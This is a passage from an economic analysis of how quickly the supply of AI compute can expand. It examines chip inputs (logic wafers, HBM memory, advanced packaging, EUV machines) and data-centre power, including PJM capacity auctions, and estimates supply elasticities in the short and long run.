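Here Y* is the output the economy can sustain without strain, Y is actual output, g is the normal rate of growth, and α is the share of any excess that becomes permanent capacity in the next period. If α is zero, capacity grows at rate g regardless of demand. If α is above zero, the strain from a single jump in demand fades. For example, if g is zero, α is 0.5, capacity starts at 100 and demand stays at 120, the gap shrinks from 20 to 10, then 5, then 2.5.

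When demand keeps growing faster than normal, the gap between demand and capacity never closes. For AI, Y is the compute that buyers would take at the old price. Suppose that capacity would normally grow 1.7-fold a year, as Patel expects after 2027, while the compute buyers want triples every year. With α at 0.5, demand settles at about two and a half times capacity, and capacity then triples every year too. Buyers would face a severe shortage every year even though supply was growing as fast as demand, so persistently high prices would be very weak evidence of how far supply could eventually expand.

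This fits the AI build-out because much of the work is reorganisation, such as converting memory lines to HBM or getting Carl Zeiss to make more mirrors. Mason and Jayadev use the example of a power station, which takes years to build and makes sense only if a utility or a large customer commits to buying the electricity and somebody else builds the transmission lines. Companies can't make these decisions by looking at today's prices, which strengthens the case for the cloud companies' advance purchase promises.

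However, the formula sets no hard limit on how fast capacity can follow demand. If the shortage of EUV machines lasts until 2030, α for logic wafers is close to zero until then, and the ceiling describes supply better than the formula does.

Most of the evidence behind the idea also comes from slumps. American output per person was about 11 per cent below its earlier trend in mid-2009 and about 14 per cent below it at the start of 2020, even though the usual signs of idle capacity had gone by then. Capacity seems to have fallen with demand. There is less evidence that capacity rises with demand, but it includes the wartime economy and solar power, whose costs fell by nearly 90 per cent between 2010 and 2021 after subsidies and regulation had created a market. Mason and Jayadev don't try to measure the speed limit, and they accept that a speed limit and a ceiling can lead to the same predictions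 over a single year. Telling them apart requires a long rise in demand, which the AI industry is now going through.

### Whether AI spending raises prices across the economy

In 2021, a chip shortage held back carmakers, and new and used vehicles accounted for most of the early acceleration in US inflation, although they made up only about 7 per cent of consumer spending. In theory, a shortage in one industry shouldn't raise the overall price level much, because people who spend more on the scarce good spend less on others. Mason and Jayadev point out that prices elsewhere didn't fall to compensate.

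Memory could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises*, published in May 2026 on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, reported that AI demand had been pushing up prices for two years and that the increases were reaching buyers of consumer electronics. There was also some evidence of higher energy prices. If electronics made up 2 per cent of household spending and became 10 per cent dearer, with no other price falling, inflation would be 0.2 percentage points higher for a year. That effect is noticeable, but much smaller than if the whole economy were at capacity.

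AI can also raise prices through expectations, before anyone runs short of chips. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) simulated an American economy in which households and companies become convinced that productivity will jump in four quarters. Households spend more because they expect higher pay, and companies invest a little more, but the economy's capacity hasn't yet grown. Output and inflation both rise, and the central bank raises interest rates.

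If the productivity gains arrive, capacity grows, inflation falls back towards 2 per cent and interest rates can come down. If they don't, growth in output and investment drops sharply while inflation stays high. In another run of the simulation, the central bank didn't raise rates, and inflation stayed above target even though the gains arrived.

The simulation shows how optimism could cause inflation but doesn't measure whether it has. It also leaves out the chip industry, so any effect of scarce memory or electricity would be additional. Its starting point was realistic, though. US productivity growth had averaged 1.11 per cent a year since ChatGPT's release, slightly below the historical average of 1.23 per cent, and was only 0.32 per cent in the four quarters to the end of 2025.

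A central bank watching output and prices would struggle to tell which of these paths the economy was on. Simone Lenzu, who wrote the New York analysis, notes that output rises both when demand is overheating and when AI is raising the economy's capacity, and that the data can look identical for years. This is the same problem as with the carmakers, but without the exports and exchange rates that Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar used to separate the two causes.

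If the central bank raises interest rates in response to inflation, the supply of compute also suffers. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies for the first time spent more on capital investment than their operations earned. They have since borrowed more than $100 billion, and special-purpose companies have also borrowed to build data centres. Higher rates would make every new site more expensive to finance. The St. Louis Fed economists add that tighter credit could slow the adoption of AI. Their model leaves out this effect because it assumes that productivity gains arrive on schedule whatever the interest rate.

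## How fast the output of AI chips can grow

An AI chip needs logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and chipmakers were short of all three in 2026. The three differ in how quickly new capacity can open and in how much existing capacity AI companies can still take from makers of phones, computers and other goods. Both affect how many more chips a bigger budget can buy.

### How much of each input AI already uses

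Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and, by value, over 90 per cent of its HBM. They used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced (3- to 5-nanometre) logic wafers.

To estimate demand, the researchers worked out each designer's chip sales from company revenues and added Nvidia's and AMD's stocks. They then used the size, memory and failure rate of each design to calculate how many wafers and how much HBM and packaging those chips had needed. To estimate wafer supply, they divided TSMC's revenue from each generation by the estimated price of a wafer, then scaled up slightly because TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced wafers. This gave 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers. They put the HBM market at about $31.6 billion, based on Micron's figures, and packaging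 supply at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, based on industry estimates. TSMC makes the calculating parts about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, so the researchers compared each year's chips with the supply of the preceding months.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity and the designers don't report how many chips they sell, so the researchers repeated the calculation with different values for these inputs. They also left out any stocks that Google and Amazon held, which probably makes the shares slightly too low. These errors are far too small to close the gap between 12 and 90 per cent.

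The four designers could have doubled their use of advanced wafers by taking about 14 per cent of the wafers that everyone else was using. Taking all the packaging capacity that other companies used would have increased their own by at most 11 per cent. When the total supply of an input is fixed, a small buyer can easily expand by outbidding others, but a dominant buyer can't.

This can be put as a formula. Let a be AI's share of an input and η_T the elasticity of its total supply. Let ε be the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply to AI is then

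η_AI = η_T/a + ε · (1 − a)/a

The first term is extra production, all of which goes to AI. The second is what other buyers give up. Suppose that factories can barely expand, so η_T is 0.1, and that ε is 0.3.

| AI's share of the input | Elasticity of supply to AI |
|---|---|
| 12 per cent | 3.0 |
| 60 per cent | 0.37 |
| 86 per cent | 0.17 |
| 100 per cent | 0.10 |

The two middle rows show AI's shares of 3-nanometre wafers that Dwarkesh Patel gave for 2026 and the end of 2027. Supply to AI becomes about eight times less elastic between the first row and the second, although the factories have not changed. AI's share rose partly because its chips moved to a newer manufacturing process. Most of Nvidia's 2025 chips used a version of the 5-nanometre process, while its Vera Rubin chips use 3-nanometre wafers, for which phone makers were already competing.

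### Logic wafers

To make a logic wafer, a factory shines light through a pattern onto a silicon disc coated with light-sensitive material, and repeats this for many layers. The work takes place in clean rooms because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. Clean rooms are a large part of why a new factory takes two to four years to build. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new generation, building the capacity and reaching full production takes five to seven years.

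TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025. CNAS reported in May 2026 that they had run near or above 100 per cent since late 2025, partly because TSMC had postponed maintenance. TSMC had turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Customers had booked its 2-nanometre lines through 2028, and had reserved all the output of a fourth Arizona factory before construction began.

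The spare capacity of early 2025 helps explain why TSMC invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Phone and computer sales had slumped after the pandemic, and AI used so few wafers that even rapid growth in AI chips could fit into existing factories. TSMC spent about half of its sales on new capacity in 2022, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, and about a third by 2026. Other suppliers were cautious too. Between 2024 and 2026 the five largest cloud companies raised their planned yearly capital spending by 190 per cent, to $677 billion, while the 50 or so largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment raised theirs by only 45 per cent.

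TSMC has since become bolder, raising its 2026 budget from $52 billion to $56 billion in January to $60 billion to $64 billion by July, about 50% more than it spent in 2025. Wei said the main reason for the increase was customers' demand, and the second was that TSMC was paying more for its tools. Part of the extra money therefore bought more expensive machines rather than more of them.

In October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent but left its capital spending budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Its executives said that spending in 2026 to 2028 would be far higher than in the previous three years, but wouldn't give a figure for 2027. Analysts expected $75 billion on average, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). In April they had expected about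 $65 billion.

TSMC was building nearly 20 factories in October, including packaging plants. It normally stops adding capacity for a generation of chip technology once capacity reaches its target, but it made an exception for 3-nanometre wafers. A new factory in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2027, a second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027.

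An earlier TSMC chart showed its 3- and 5-nanometre capacity growing by about 25 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, and Wei said in July that the figure was now higher. If that capacity grows by 25 per cent in 2027 and 2-nanometre capacity doubles, TSMC's total capacity at 5 nanometres or better grows by about a third, with each generation weighted by its share of revenue. Patel assumed 1.2-fold growth from new factories. Using 1.33 instead raises his forecast for compute growth, once AI has no more wafers to take, from 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold a year. This calculation is rough, because a five-year average may not hold for 2027 and weighting by revenue exaggerates the contribution of expensive 2-nanometre wafers.

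TSMC can also make more wafers without a new factory. It is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and moving production between generations, and it could take more capacity from phones. In the third quarter of 2026 phones brought in 21 per cent of its revenue and high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, 68 per cent. Giving all its phone capacity to high-performance computing would increase that business once, by less than a third. TSMC shows no sign of doing so, and its phone revenue rose 10 per cent that quarter. AI agents also need more ordinary processors, about one for each AI chip by Morgan Stanley's estimate, compared with one for every 12 in chatbot systems. Many of those processors are made on the same advanced lines, which leaves fewer wafers for AI chips.

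High prices have played little part in this. Wei said that customers couldn't survive if TSMC suddenly charged them four or five times as much, and that he didn't want to force them out of the market. TSMC instead plans from its customers' forecasts, which it discounts because, according to Wei, they can be wrong in total even if each customer is honest. It also checks how far customers have got with their data centres, so that its chips don't end up in storage. This caution protects TSMC from phantom orders like those that led to the 2022 glut, but it also means that TSMC builds too little if the forecasts turn out to be right.

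In October Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their forecasts (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona, but Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. The most ambitious new entrant is Terafab, a factory project led by Elon Musk, and The Economist doubted that it would produce anything before 2028. TSMC is now discussing a partnership with Terafab, on condition that TSMC runs the factory.

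### Lithography machines

However much chipmakers spend, they can't add wafer capacity faster than the Dutch company ASML can deliver EUV machines, which only it makes. In October 2026 ASML said that its capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, even though it planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and perhaps by another 30 per cent in 2028 (Gore-Langton (2026), *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). ASML was looking for ways to go further in 2028, and some customers had expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030 (Nordqvist (2026), *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Expressions of interest don't commit customers to buy, and ASML has to hire staff and order parts long before it gets paid.

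Even a large rise in ASML's output adds slowly to the world's wafer capacity, because factories keep their machines for many years. Suppose that at the end of 2026 the world has as many machines as ASML makes in six years at its current rate. If ASML raises its output by 30 per cent in 2027 and again in 2028, the number of installed machines grows by 22 per cent in the first year and 23 per cent in the second. If output stays flat, the number still grows by 17 and then 14 per cent. A 69 per cent rise in ASML's yearly output over two years therefore adds nine percentage points to growth in 2028.

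Faster expansion also depends on ASML's suppliers, above all Carl Zeiss. More precise machines won't help much this decade, because TSMC plans to adopt ASML's High-NA machines only in 2030, when Wei expects them to be mature and cheap enough. Until then chipmakers have to get more out of the machines they already own. They paid ASML €3.29 billion for servicing and upgrades in the third quarter, more than a quarter of its sales. An upgraded machine can process more wafers, but only if the rest of the factory can handle them.

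In July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but by October he described the supply of chipmaking tools as tight. Tool supply is therefore likely to limit the output of logic wafers until at least 2028, and quite possibly until 2030.

### Memory

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make memory on silicon wafers in clean rooms much like those used for logic chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked layers of DRAM, so these companies can make more of it by using wafers that would otherwise go to the standard DRAM in phones and computers.

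Moving wafers from standard DRAM to HBM reduces total memory output, because a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. If a factory with 100 wafers moves 20 of them to HBM, phone and computer makers lose 20 per cent of its standard DRAM. AI companies gain only as much memory as five to seven wafers of standard DRAM would provide, so the factory's total output of memory falls by 13 to 15 per cent.

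Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025, CNAS reports, and flash memory prices rose by more than 300 per cent. Analysts expected the shortage to shrink the phone and computer markets by 11 to 13 per cent. If it does, device makers will buy only about an eighth less memory at roughly seven times the price, which implies an ε of about 0.07. Manufacturers probably also put less memory in each device, which would make ε higher. Data-centre owners have adjusted too. Meta said it would keep some older data centres running for longer because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough.

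The response of production has also been small. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328 per cent higher than a year earlier and its operating profit 632 per cent higher. With an operating margin of 80 per cent, this implies that its costs rose about 63 per cent. If output rose as much as costs, the average price rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level, and the elasticity of supply was about 0.5.

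Output probably rose less than that. SK Hynix expects the DRAM demand that the market can meet to grow by about 25 per cent in 2027. If output grew at that pace over the past year, the elasticity was about 0.18, or 0.12 with the sixfold rise in memory prices that SemiAnalysis reported. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the growth would have happened without higher prices. With a total elasticity of 0.15, an ε of 0.07 and slightly more than half of all DRAM going to AI, the elasticity of memory supply to AI buyers is about 0.3.

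Memory makers cut their investment during the last glut and are now raising it. SK Hynix says it will invest significantly more in 2027 than in 2026. Its M15X factory should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and the first factory at its new site in Yongin comes next. The company has enough money to invest more, since it plans to return about 100 trillion won (roughly $75 billion) to shareholders for 2026.

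The company is constructing new buildings sooner than planned. Because it still fears a glut, it will open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). An empty building costs much less than a full factory and can save a lot of time later. If other memory makers do the same, memory output should respond faster to the next rise in demand than it has to this one.

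Long contracts also reduce the risk of overbuilding. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Customers pay deposits, and prices can move only within agreed limits. Counting deals still under negotiation, the company considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out until 2029. It keeps the rest of its capacity flexible to respond to the market.

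Like the cloud companies' advance purchase promises, the contracts should make supply more elastic in the long run, but in the short run they make it less elastic for buyers without one. If contracts cover half of the supply at nearly fixed prices, other buyers have to bid for the rest, and a small change in demand can move the open-market price a lot.

SK Hynix said that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. To get more chips out of the supply, some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are moving from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer stacks. The same number of layers is then enough for up to 50 per cent more chips, each with less memory. Denser layers in the next generation of HBM should make up for much of the lost memory.

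### Advanced packaging

Packaging, the main limit on AI chips in 2023, offers the strongest evidence that chip supply can expand quickly. At the end of that year, TSMC could process about 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month. It could process 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to the industry estimates that Epoch AI used. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years.

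Packaging could expand this quickly partly because it needs less money than making wafers. TSMC spends only 10 to 20 per cent of its capital budget on packaging, testing and making masks (the templates for circuit patterns) combined. There is no good public record of what TSMC charged for CoWoS, but even if the price had doubled over those two years, the elasticity would have been about 2.3. Some of the expansion would have happened at the old price, but TSMC clearly built most of it because AI companies wanted more.

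Packaging capacity is still short. CNAS reported in May 2026 that the shortage was easing, but Wei said in July that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a rival packaging technology from Intel, because chips that Intel packages still need TSMC's wafers. Demand had grown about as fast as capacity, as Mason and Jayadev's speed limit predicts.

Expansion also exposed smaller bottlenecks. In 2026 TSMC had to spend more on machines for testing finished chips, because some customers' products needed more testing. Chips that manage power in data centres were also scarce, although manufacturers make them with much older processes. These power chips are unlikely to limit output for long, because more suppliers can make them and they are so cheap compared with an AI chip that buyers would pay a great deal to get them.

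### Elasticity in the short run and the long run

The formula for combining inputs requires each input's share of the cost of a chip. HBM is the most expensive component, according to Epoch AI. A reasonable guess is that memory makes up 45 per cent of the cost, logic wafers 15 per cent, and packaging and everything else 40 per cent. The elasticities are guesses too. Those for supply within a year are based on the memory estimate above, the row for a 60 per cent share in the first table, and the recent growth in packaging. Those for supply by about 2030 are based on the elasticities of around 1 to 2.4 that economists found for equipment makers and busy factories, and on the assumption that most of the factories now under construction will have opened but lithography machines will still limit wafer output somewhat.

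| | Within a year | By about 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Logic wafers | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Packaging and the rest | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| AI chips overall | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 2.4 |
| Chips after spending doubles | 1.17 to 1.30 times | 1.33 to 1.63 times |

The short-run range is just above the 0.25 that Patel's forecast requires. If AI companies took nearly all of the 3-nanometre wafers, the elasticity of wafer supply to AI would fall to about 0.1 and the bottom of the overall range to 0.24, which would bring his figure into the range. Patel expects AI companies to take that share by about the end of 2027, so chip supply could become less elastic before the new factories make it more elastic.

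The long-run range is much wider because nobody knows how much memory makers and ASML will expand. If the elasticity is near the top of the range, chip supply would respond to spending about as much as output does at an ordinary busy American factory. If it is near the bottom, about 60 per cent of the effect of extra spending in 2030 would still be higher prices.

The table leaves out improvements in chip design, which add computing power at any level of spending. It also assumes that every designer needs memory and wafers in fixed proportions. The 8-layer stacks show that this is too strict, so the true short-run elasticity may be slightly higher. Chip designers' profit margins also complicate the estimates, because if Nvidia raises its own price when chips are scarce, buyers pay more but the factories that could expand get none of the extra money.

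The short-run figures apply to a lab that decides to double its spending today. A lab that signed a five-year contract and paid a deposit in 2026 could get a supply response closer to the long-run one, because its supplier could order machines and build clean rooms before the lab needed the chips.

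## How fast data centres and their power supply can grow

Developers can build a data centre faster than a chipmaker can build a factory, but some of the equipment that brings in the power takes much longer to arrive.

### From empty land to running chips

A developer needs land, building permits, and either a grid connection or its own power station. Large transformers lower the voltage of the transmission network to a level the site can use. Nearly all the electricity the chips draw turns into heat, so the cooling has to grow in step with the power supply. Electricians and pipefitters then have to install the equipment.

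The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database based on satellite images and permits. Electrical equipment takes longer. Gallino, a professor at the Wharton business school, puts the wait for a large transformer at about two and a half years, while *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (Liu and Mays, 2026) gives three to five years, based on a 2024 government report. The wait for a new gas turbine has reached five to seven years, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026).

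| Need | Typical wait | What more money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Months to years, depending on the place | Buy a site that already has permits, or build elsewhere |
| Building, cooling and wiring | Under two years | Pay overtime and attract crews from other projects |
| Large transformers | 2.5 to 5 years | Reserve factory slots early |
| Gas turbines | 5 to 7 years | Reserve slots early, or use smaller engines |
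| Transmission lines | Years, largely for permits | Very little |

Developers can finish a site in two years despite these waits because they order equipment early and look for places where the grid has spare capacity. Labour is harder to plan for. An American electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, so a builder who offers higher pay mostly attracts electricians from other projects.

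Extra money for equipment also tends to move one buyer up the queue. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, paid $5.3 billion for full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec GE. The purchase secured its own supply but didn't immediately increase global transformer production.

Buyers have good reason to pay more for power that arrives sooner. By Dylan Patel's figures, a megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year. Liu and Mays quote construction costs of $2.1 million to $2.3 million per megawatt for recent gas plants in the region served by PJM, the largest American grid operator. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, a developer could pay double for the plant and still save money if the power arrived about three months sooner.

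Money helps less against local opposition. After electricity bills rose by 20 per cent in parts of New Jersey, both candidates for governor in 2025 campaigned on the cost of power. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building data centres, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has rallied residents against proposed sites.

### How PJM turns scarcity into a price

PJM runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, including northern Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centres. It holds auctions to set what it pays power companies to have plants available in a future year, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. PJM counts each plant at its maximum output, adjusted for how reliably it would run when the grid is under most strain. It works out how much capacity would limit expected outages to one day in ten years, and offers a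 higher price the further supply falls below that target. Every seller it accepts gets the same price, which is capped.

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows how quickly the market tightened. The reserve margin is the percentage by which capacity exceeds peak demand.

| Year from June | Price per megawatt-day | Target reserve margin | Actual reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
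| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The auction for 2027/28, held in December 2025, was the first in PJM's history to fall short of the target. The price hit the cap, and PJM (2025) reported a shortfall of 6,623 megawatts, which it later revised to 6,516. Data centres accounted for 97 per cent of the more than 5,000 megawatts that large new customers had added to expected demand. Gallino puts their share of all projected growth at 94 per cent. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40 per cent of the auction's cost, about $6.6 billion of $16.4 billion, to data centres expected to open in 2027 and 2028.

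In July 2026 the auction for 2028/29 also ended at the price cap, and the shortfall grew to 6,831 megawatts. Forecast demand had risen by 1,375 megawatts, but new plants and upgrades added only 525 megawatts. The next auction, due in December 2026, will still have a price cap and a price floor, according to the credit analyst Hong.

PJM had 186,134 megawatts of generating capacity in the July 2024 auction, when the price first jumped. Two years later it had 193,379 megawatts, 3.9 per cent more, and the price was 11 times its level before the jump. Even if the higher price caused all of that growth, the supply elasticity was only about 0.02.

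Lifting the price cap would have added little capacity immediately. When PJM reran the July 2026 auction without the cap, the price rose 71 per cent to $554.72 per megawatt-day in most of the region. The total bill rose by $13.3 billion for only 77 more megawatts, because all the other year-round capacity on offer had already been sold under the cap. However, the rerun used the same offers, and owners might have offered more capacity if they had expected a higher price.

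These figures understate how much supply could eventually respond. PJM held the December 2025 auction about 18 months before the plants had to be ready and the July 2026 one about 23 months before, instead of the usual three years or more. That is too little time to order a turbine and build a gas plant. The starting price was also too low to pay for new plants. Liu and Mays quote estimates that a new gas plant has to recover roughly $663 to $813 per megawatt-day. A capacity payment at the cap covers less than half of that, and the owner has to earn the rest by selling electricity.

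High prices kept old plants open. After the first price jump, the owners of 17 units totalling about 1,100 megawatts cancelled plans to close them, according to the American Public Power Association. A separate PJM programme attracted proposals for more than 11,000 megawatts of new plants and upgrades. Even if companies completed them all, the elasticity of supply would be only about 0.04.

The cap exists because voters dislike high bills, but it also discourages investment in new plants. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop", in which governments hold prices down, too little new supply arrives, and they have to intervene again (Howland, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, 2026).

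### Running existing plants harder

In *Certificates without Electrons*, Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) reported far higher elasticities for parts of PJM, with 31.64 in the ComEd zone around Chicago and 8.13 in the AEP zone. Like Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar, they needed changes in demand that had little to do with producers' costs, so they used those caused by weather and industrial output. They also controlled for changes in supply, such as fuel costs.

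These estimates measure how much more electricity existing plants produce when the hourly price rises. PJM usually has idle plants, so supply from existing plants can be very elastic even when the supply of new plants is almost fixed.

The exact elasticities are doubtful, though. The researchers' formula sets the percentage rise in price equal to the percentage rise in demand divided by the elasticity. They estimate that AI raises prices in the ComEd zone by about 25 per cent. With an elasticity of 31.64, demand would have to grow ninefold to have that effect. The published numbers may be slopes, in units of electricity per dollar, rather than elasticities. They are therefore a poor basis for forecasting what data centres will pay.

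### When the amount of equipment is fixed

Liu and Mays built a model of what happens when power developers can't get more turbines and transformers at any price. It has two electricity markets, one based on PJM and the other on New York, which draw on the same limited stock of equipment. In each market, the price that attracts a new plant is

P = C + μ

where C is the cost of building the plant and μ is the extra amount that buyers pay because equipment is scarce. For a given stock of equipment, stronger demand raises μ but not the number of plants. The higher price only persuades some data centres not to connect.

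In their case of a moderate shortage, a capped price and a price that reflects the shortage compare as follows.

| | Capped price | Price that reflects the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price per megawatt in the PJM-like market | $8,250 | $13,104 |
| New power plants, both markets | 5,818 MW | 5,818 MW |
| New data centres, both markets | 4,585 MW | 3,567 MW |

In the second case, the price is 59 per cent higher, the same number of plants are built, and 22 per cent less data-centre capacity connects. More than half of the higher price, about $7,600, is μ.

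That result follows from assuming a fixed limit. Liu and Mays set the limit equal to PJM's shortfall in December 2025, not to what turbine factories can produce, and they suggest a rising supply curve for equipment as an extension. A fixed limit is reasonable for the next two or three years, when factories will mostly be filling existing orders. It is much less reasonable for the early 2030s, because manufacturers that expect high prices to last have time to expand.

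The model also applies to a popular proposal to make data centres build or pay for their own power plants. If the supply of equipment is fixed, such a rule changes who gets the turbines without adding any. In the model's more severe shortages, a rule that applies only in the PJM-like market draws equipment away from the neighbouring market, which then builds no new plants for its grid.

### Ways around the grid

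An on-site gas plant lets a data centre avoid the queue for a grid connection and the wait for new transmission lines. Golden and colleagues counted only 87 American data centres with on-site generation, against 12,401 without, so on-site generation has a lot of room to grow. But a large on-site plant competes for the same turbines as a utility's plant. Smaller turbines and piston engines come from different production lines. They usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity, but this matters little to an AI company that needs power quickly.

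Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt-year, compute costs about $1,140 to $1,710 for every megawatt-hour it uses. The average wholesale price in Golden and colleagues' data was $51 per megawatt-hour, or 3 to 4.5 per cent of that. If the price of electricity tripled, compute would cost only 6 to 9 per cent more. PJM's capacity price at the cap adds only about another 1 per cent. AI companies will therefore pay almost any likely price for power, and power can hold them back only if it is unavailable or comes too late.

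AI companies are also still fairly small buyers of electricity. All data centres, including those that don't run AI, used about 4.8 per cent of American electricity in 2025. The formula that gave the elasticity of wafer supply to AI works here too. Suppose that the elasticity of total supply is 0.02, as in PJM, and that other customers use 0.09 per cent less electricity when the price rises by 1 per cent, as estimated for Illinois households after one month. The elasticity of supply to data centres is then about 2, mostly because other customers cut back. In practice, governments are unlikely to let AI companies outbid households so freely, but the calculation helps explain why data centres can expand quickly on a grid that barely grows, and why their neighbours object.

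A data centre can also offer to use less power during shortages. If it cut its demand by a fifth for 35 hours a year, the top of the range that Liu and Mays consider, it would lose less than 0.1 per cent of its annual compute. In their model, a cut of that size lets about 8 per cent more data-centre capacity connect in the PJM-like market without extra turbines. PJM has announced that data centres without their own supply will have to cut back first in an emergency.

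A data centre's promise to be flexible has to be credible, however. Liu and Mays estimate that if PJM applied its existing penalties to data centres, one that falsely claimed to be flexible could expect to pay about $1,200 a year per megawatt while saving $99,000 in capacity charges. Inspections or remote controls would probably work better than fines of that size.

### How fast the largest sites are growing

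The strongest evidence that developers can overcome these obstacles is the size of the sites they have finished. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 went from no chips running at the end of February 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents less than eight months later.

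The record for power capacity has grown more slowly than the record for computing capacity. It has doubled every ten months rather than every seven, which is 2.3-fold growth a year rather than 3.3-fold. The difference, a factor of 1.4 a year, comes from chips that do more computing per watt, so better chips also relieve the shortage of power.

These records are weaker evidence about the world's total. A site of 760,000 H100-equivalents held about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing power in May 2026, and a developer that builds one very large site can choose the best location in the country. The next record sites may also take longer to build. Epoch AI first recorded Meta's Hyperion site in December 2024 and expects it to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about three years later. If Hyperion is the largest site by then, the doubling time for the record will have lengthened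 slightly, to a little over eight months.

### Chips or power, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 and 2025 the supply of chips limited AI compute more than the supply of powered data centres did. AI chip designers were using over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, while the US grid operator PJM had more power capacity than its target in both years. The rise in memory prices also suggests this. If developers had been short of powered buildings, unused chips would have piled up and buyers would have had little reason to bid up the price of memory for new chips.

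Power came closer to being the main limit in 2026. PJM's reserve margin for the year from June was only 0.3 percentage points above its target. Gallino writes that a lack of grid capacity is already slowing data-centre development, and that data centres are expected to add five to seven gigawatts of demand a year in PJM's region, compared with two to three gigawatts of new generation. But memory cost six times as much as a year earlier, and TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were full. In November, landlords were looking for new tenants for about 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity, which would be unlikely in a worldwide power shortage. Chips therefore probably remained the main limit worldwide, while power shortages limited where developers could build and delayed some projects.

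Power could become the tighter limit in PJM from June 2027, when the first auction shortfall takes effect. PJM will then have smaller reserves and a greater risk of outages, though the shortfall doesn't stop data centres from connecting. Calvin Butler, chief executive of the utility Exelon, warned that some regions could face rolling blackouts as soon as 2027.

### Why each side waits for the other

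The compute that comes online in a year is limited by the chips that manufacturers deliver or the power that developers can connect, whichever is smaller. Suppose each can support 30 gigawatts of data centres. If chipmakers expand to 40 and power companies don't, the extra chips go into storage. If only the power companies expand, their new plants have too few customers. So each could profit from expanding only if the other expands too.

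Expecting a bottleneck in one part of the supply chain can therefore help to create one in another. A turbine maker that believes EUV machines will limit chip production until 2030 has less reason to add a production line. TSMC checks its customers' progress on data centres before it expands, so slow power projects also make it more cautious.

Forecasts of power demand are also unreliable. Developers have planned about 100 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Texas alone, but Dylan Patel expects the whole world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026. According to PJM, data-centre demand in its region could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026).

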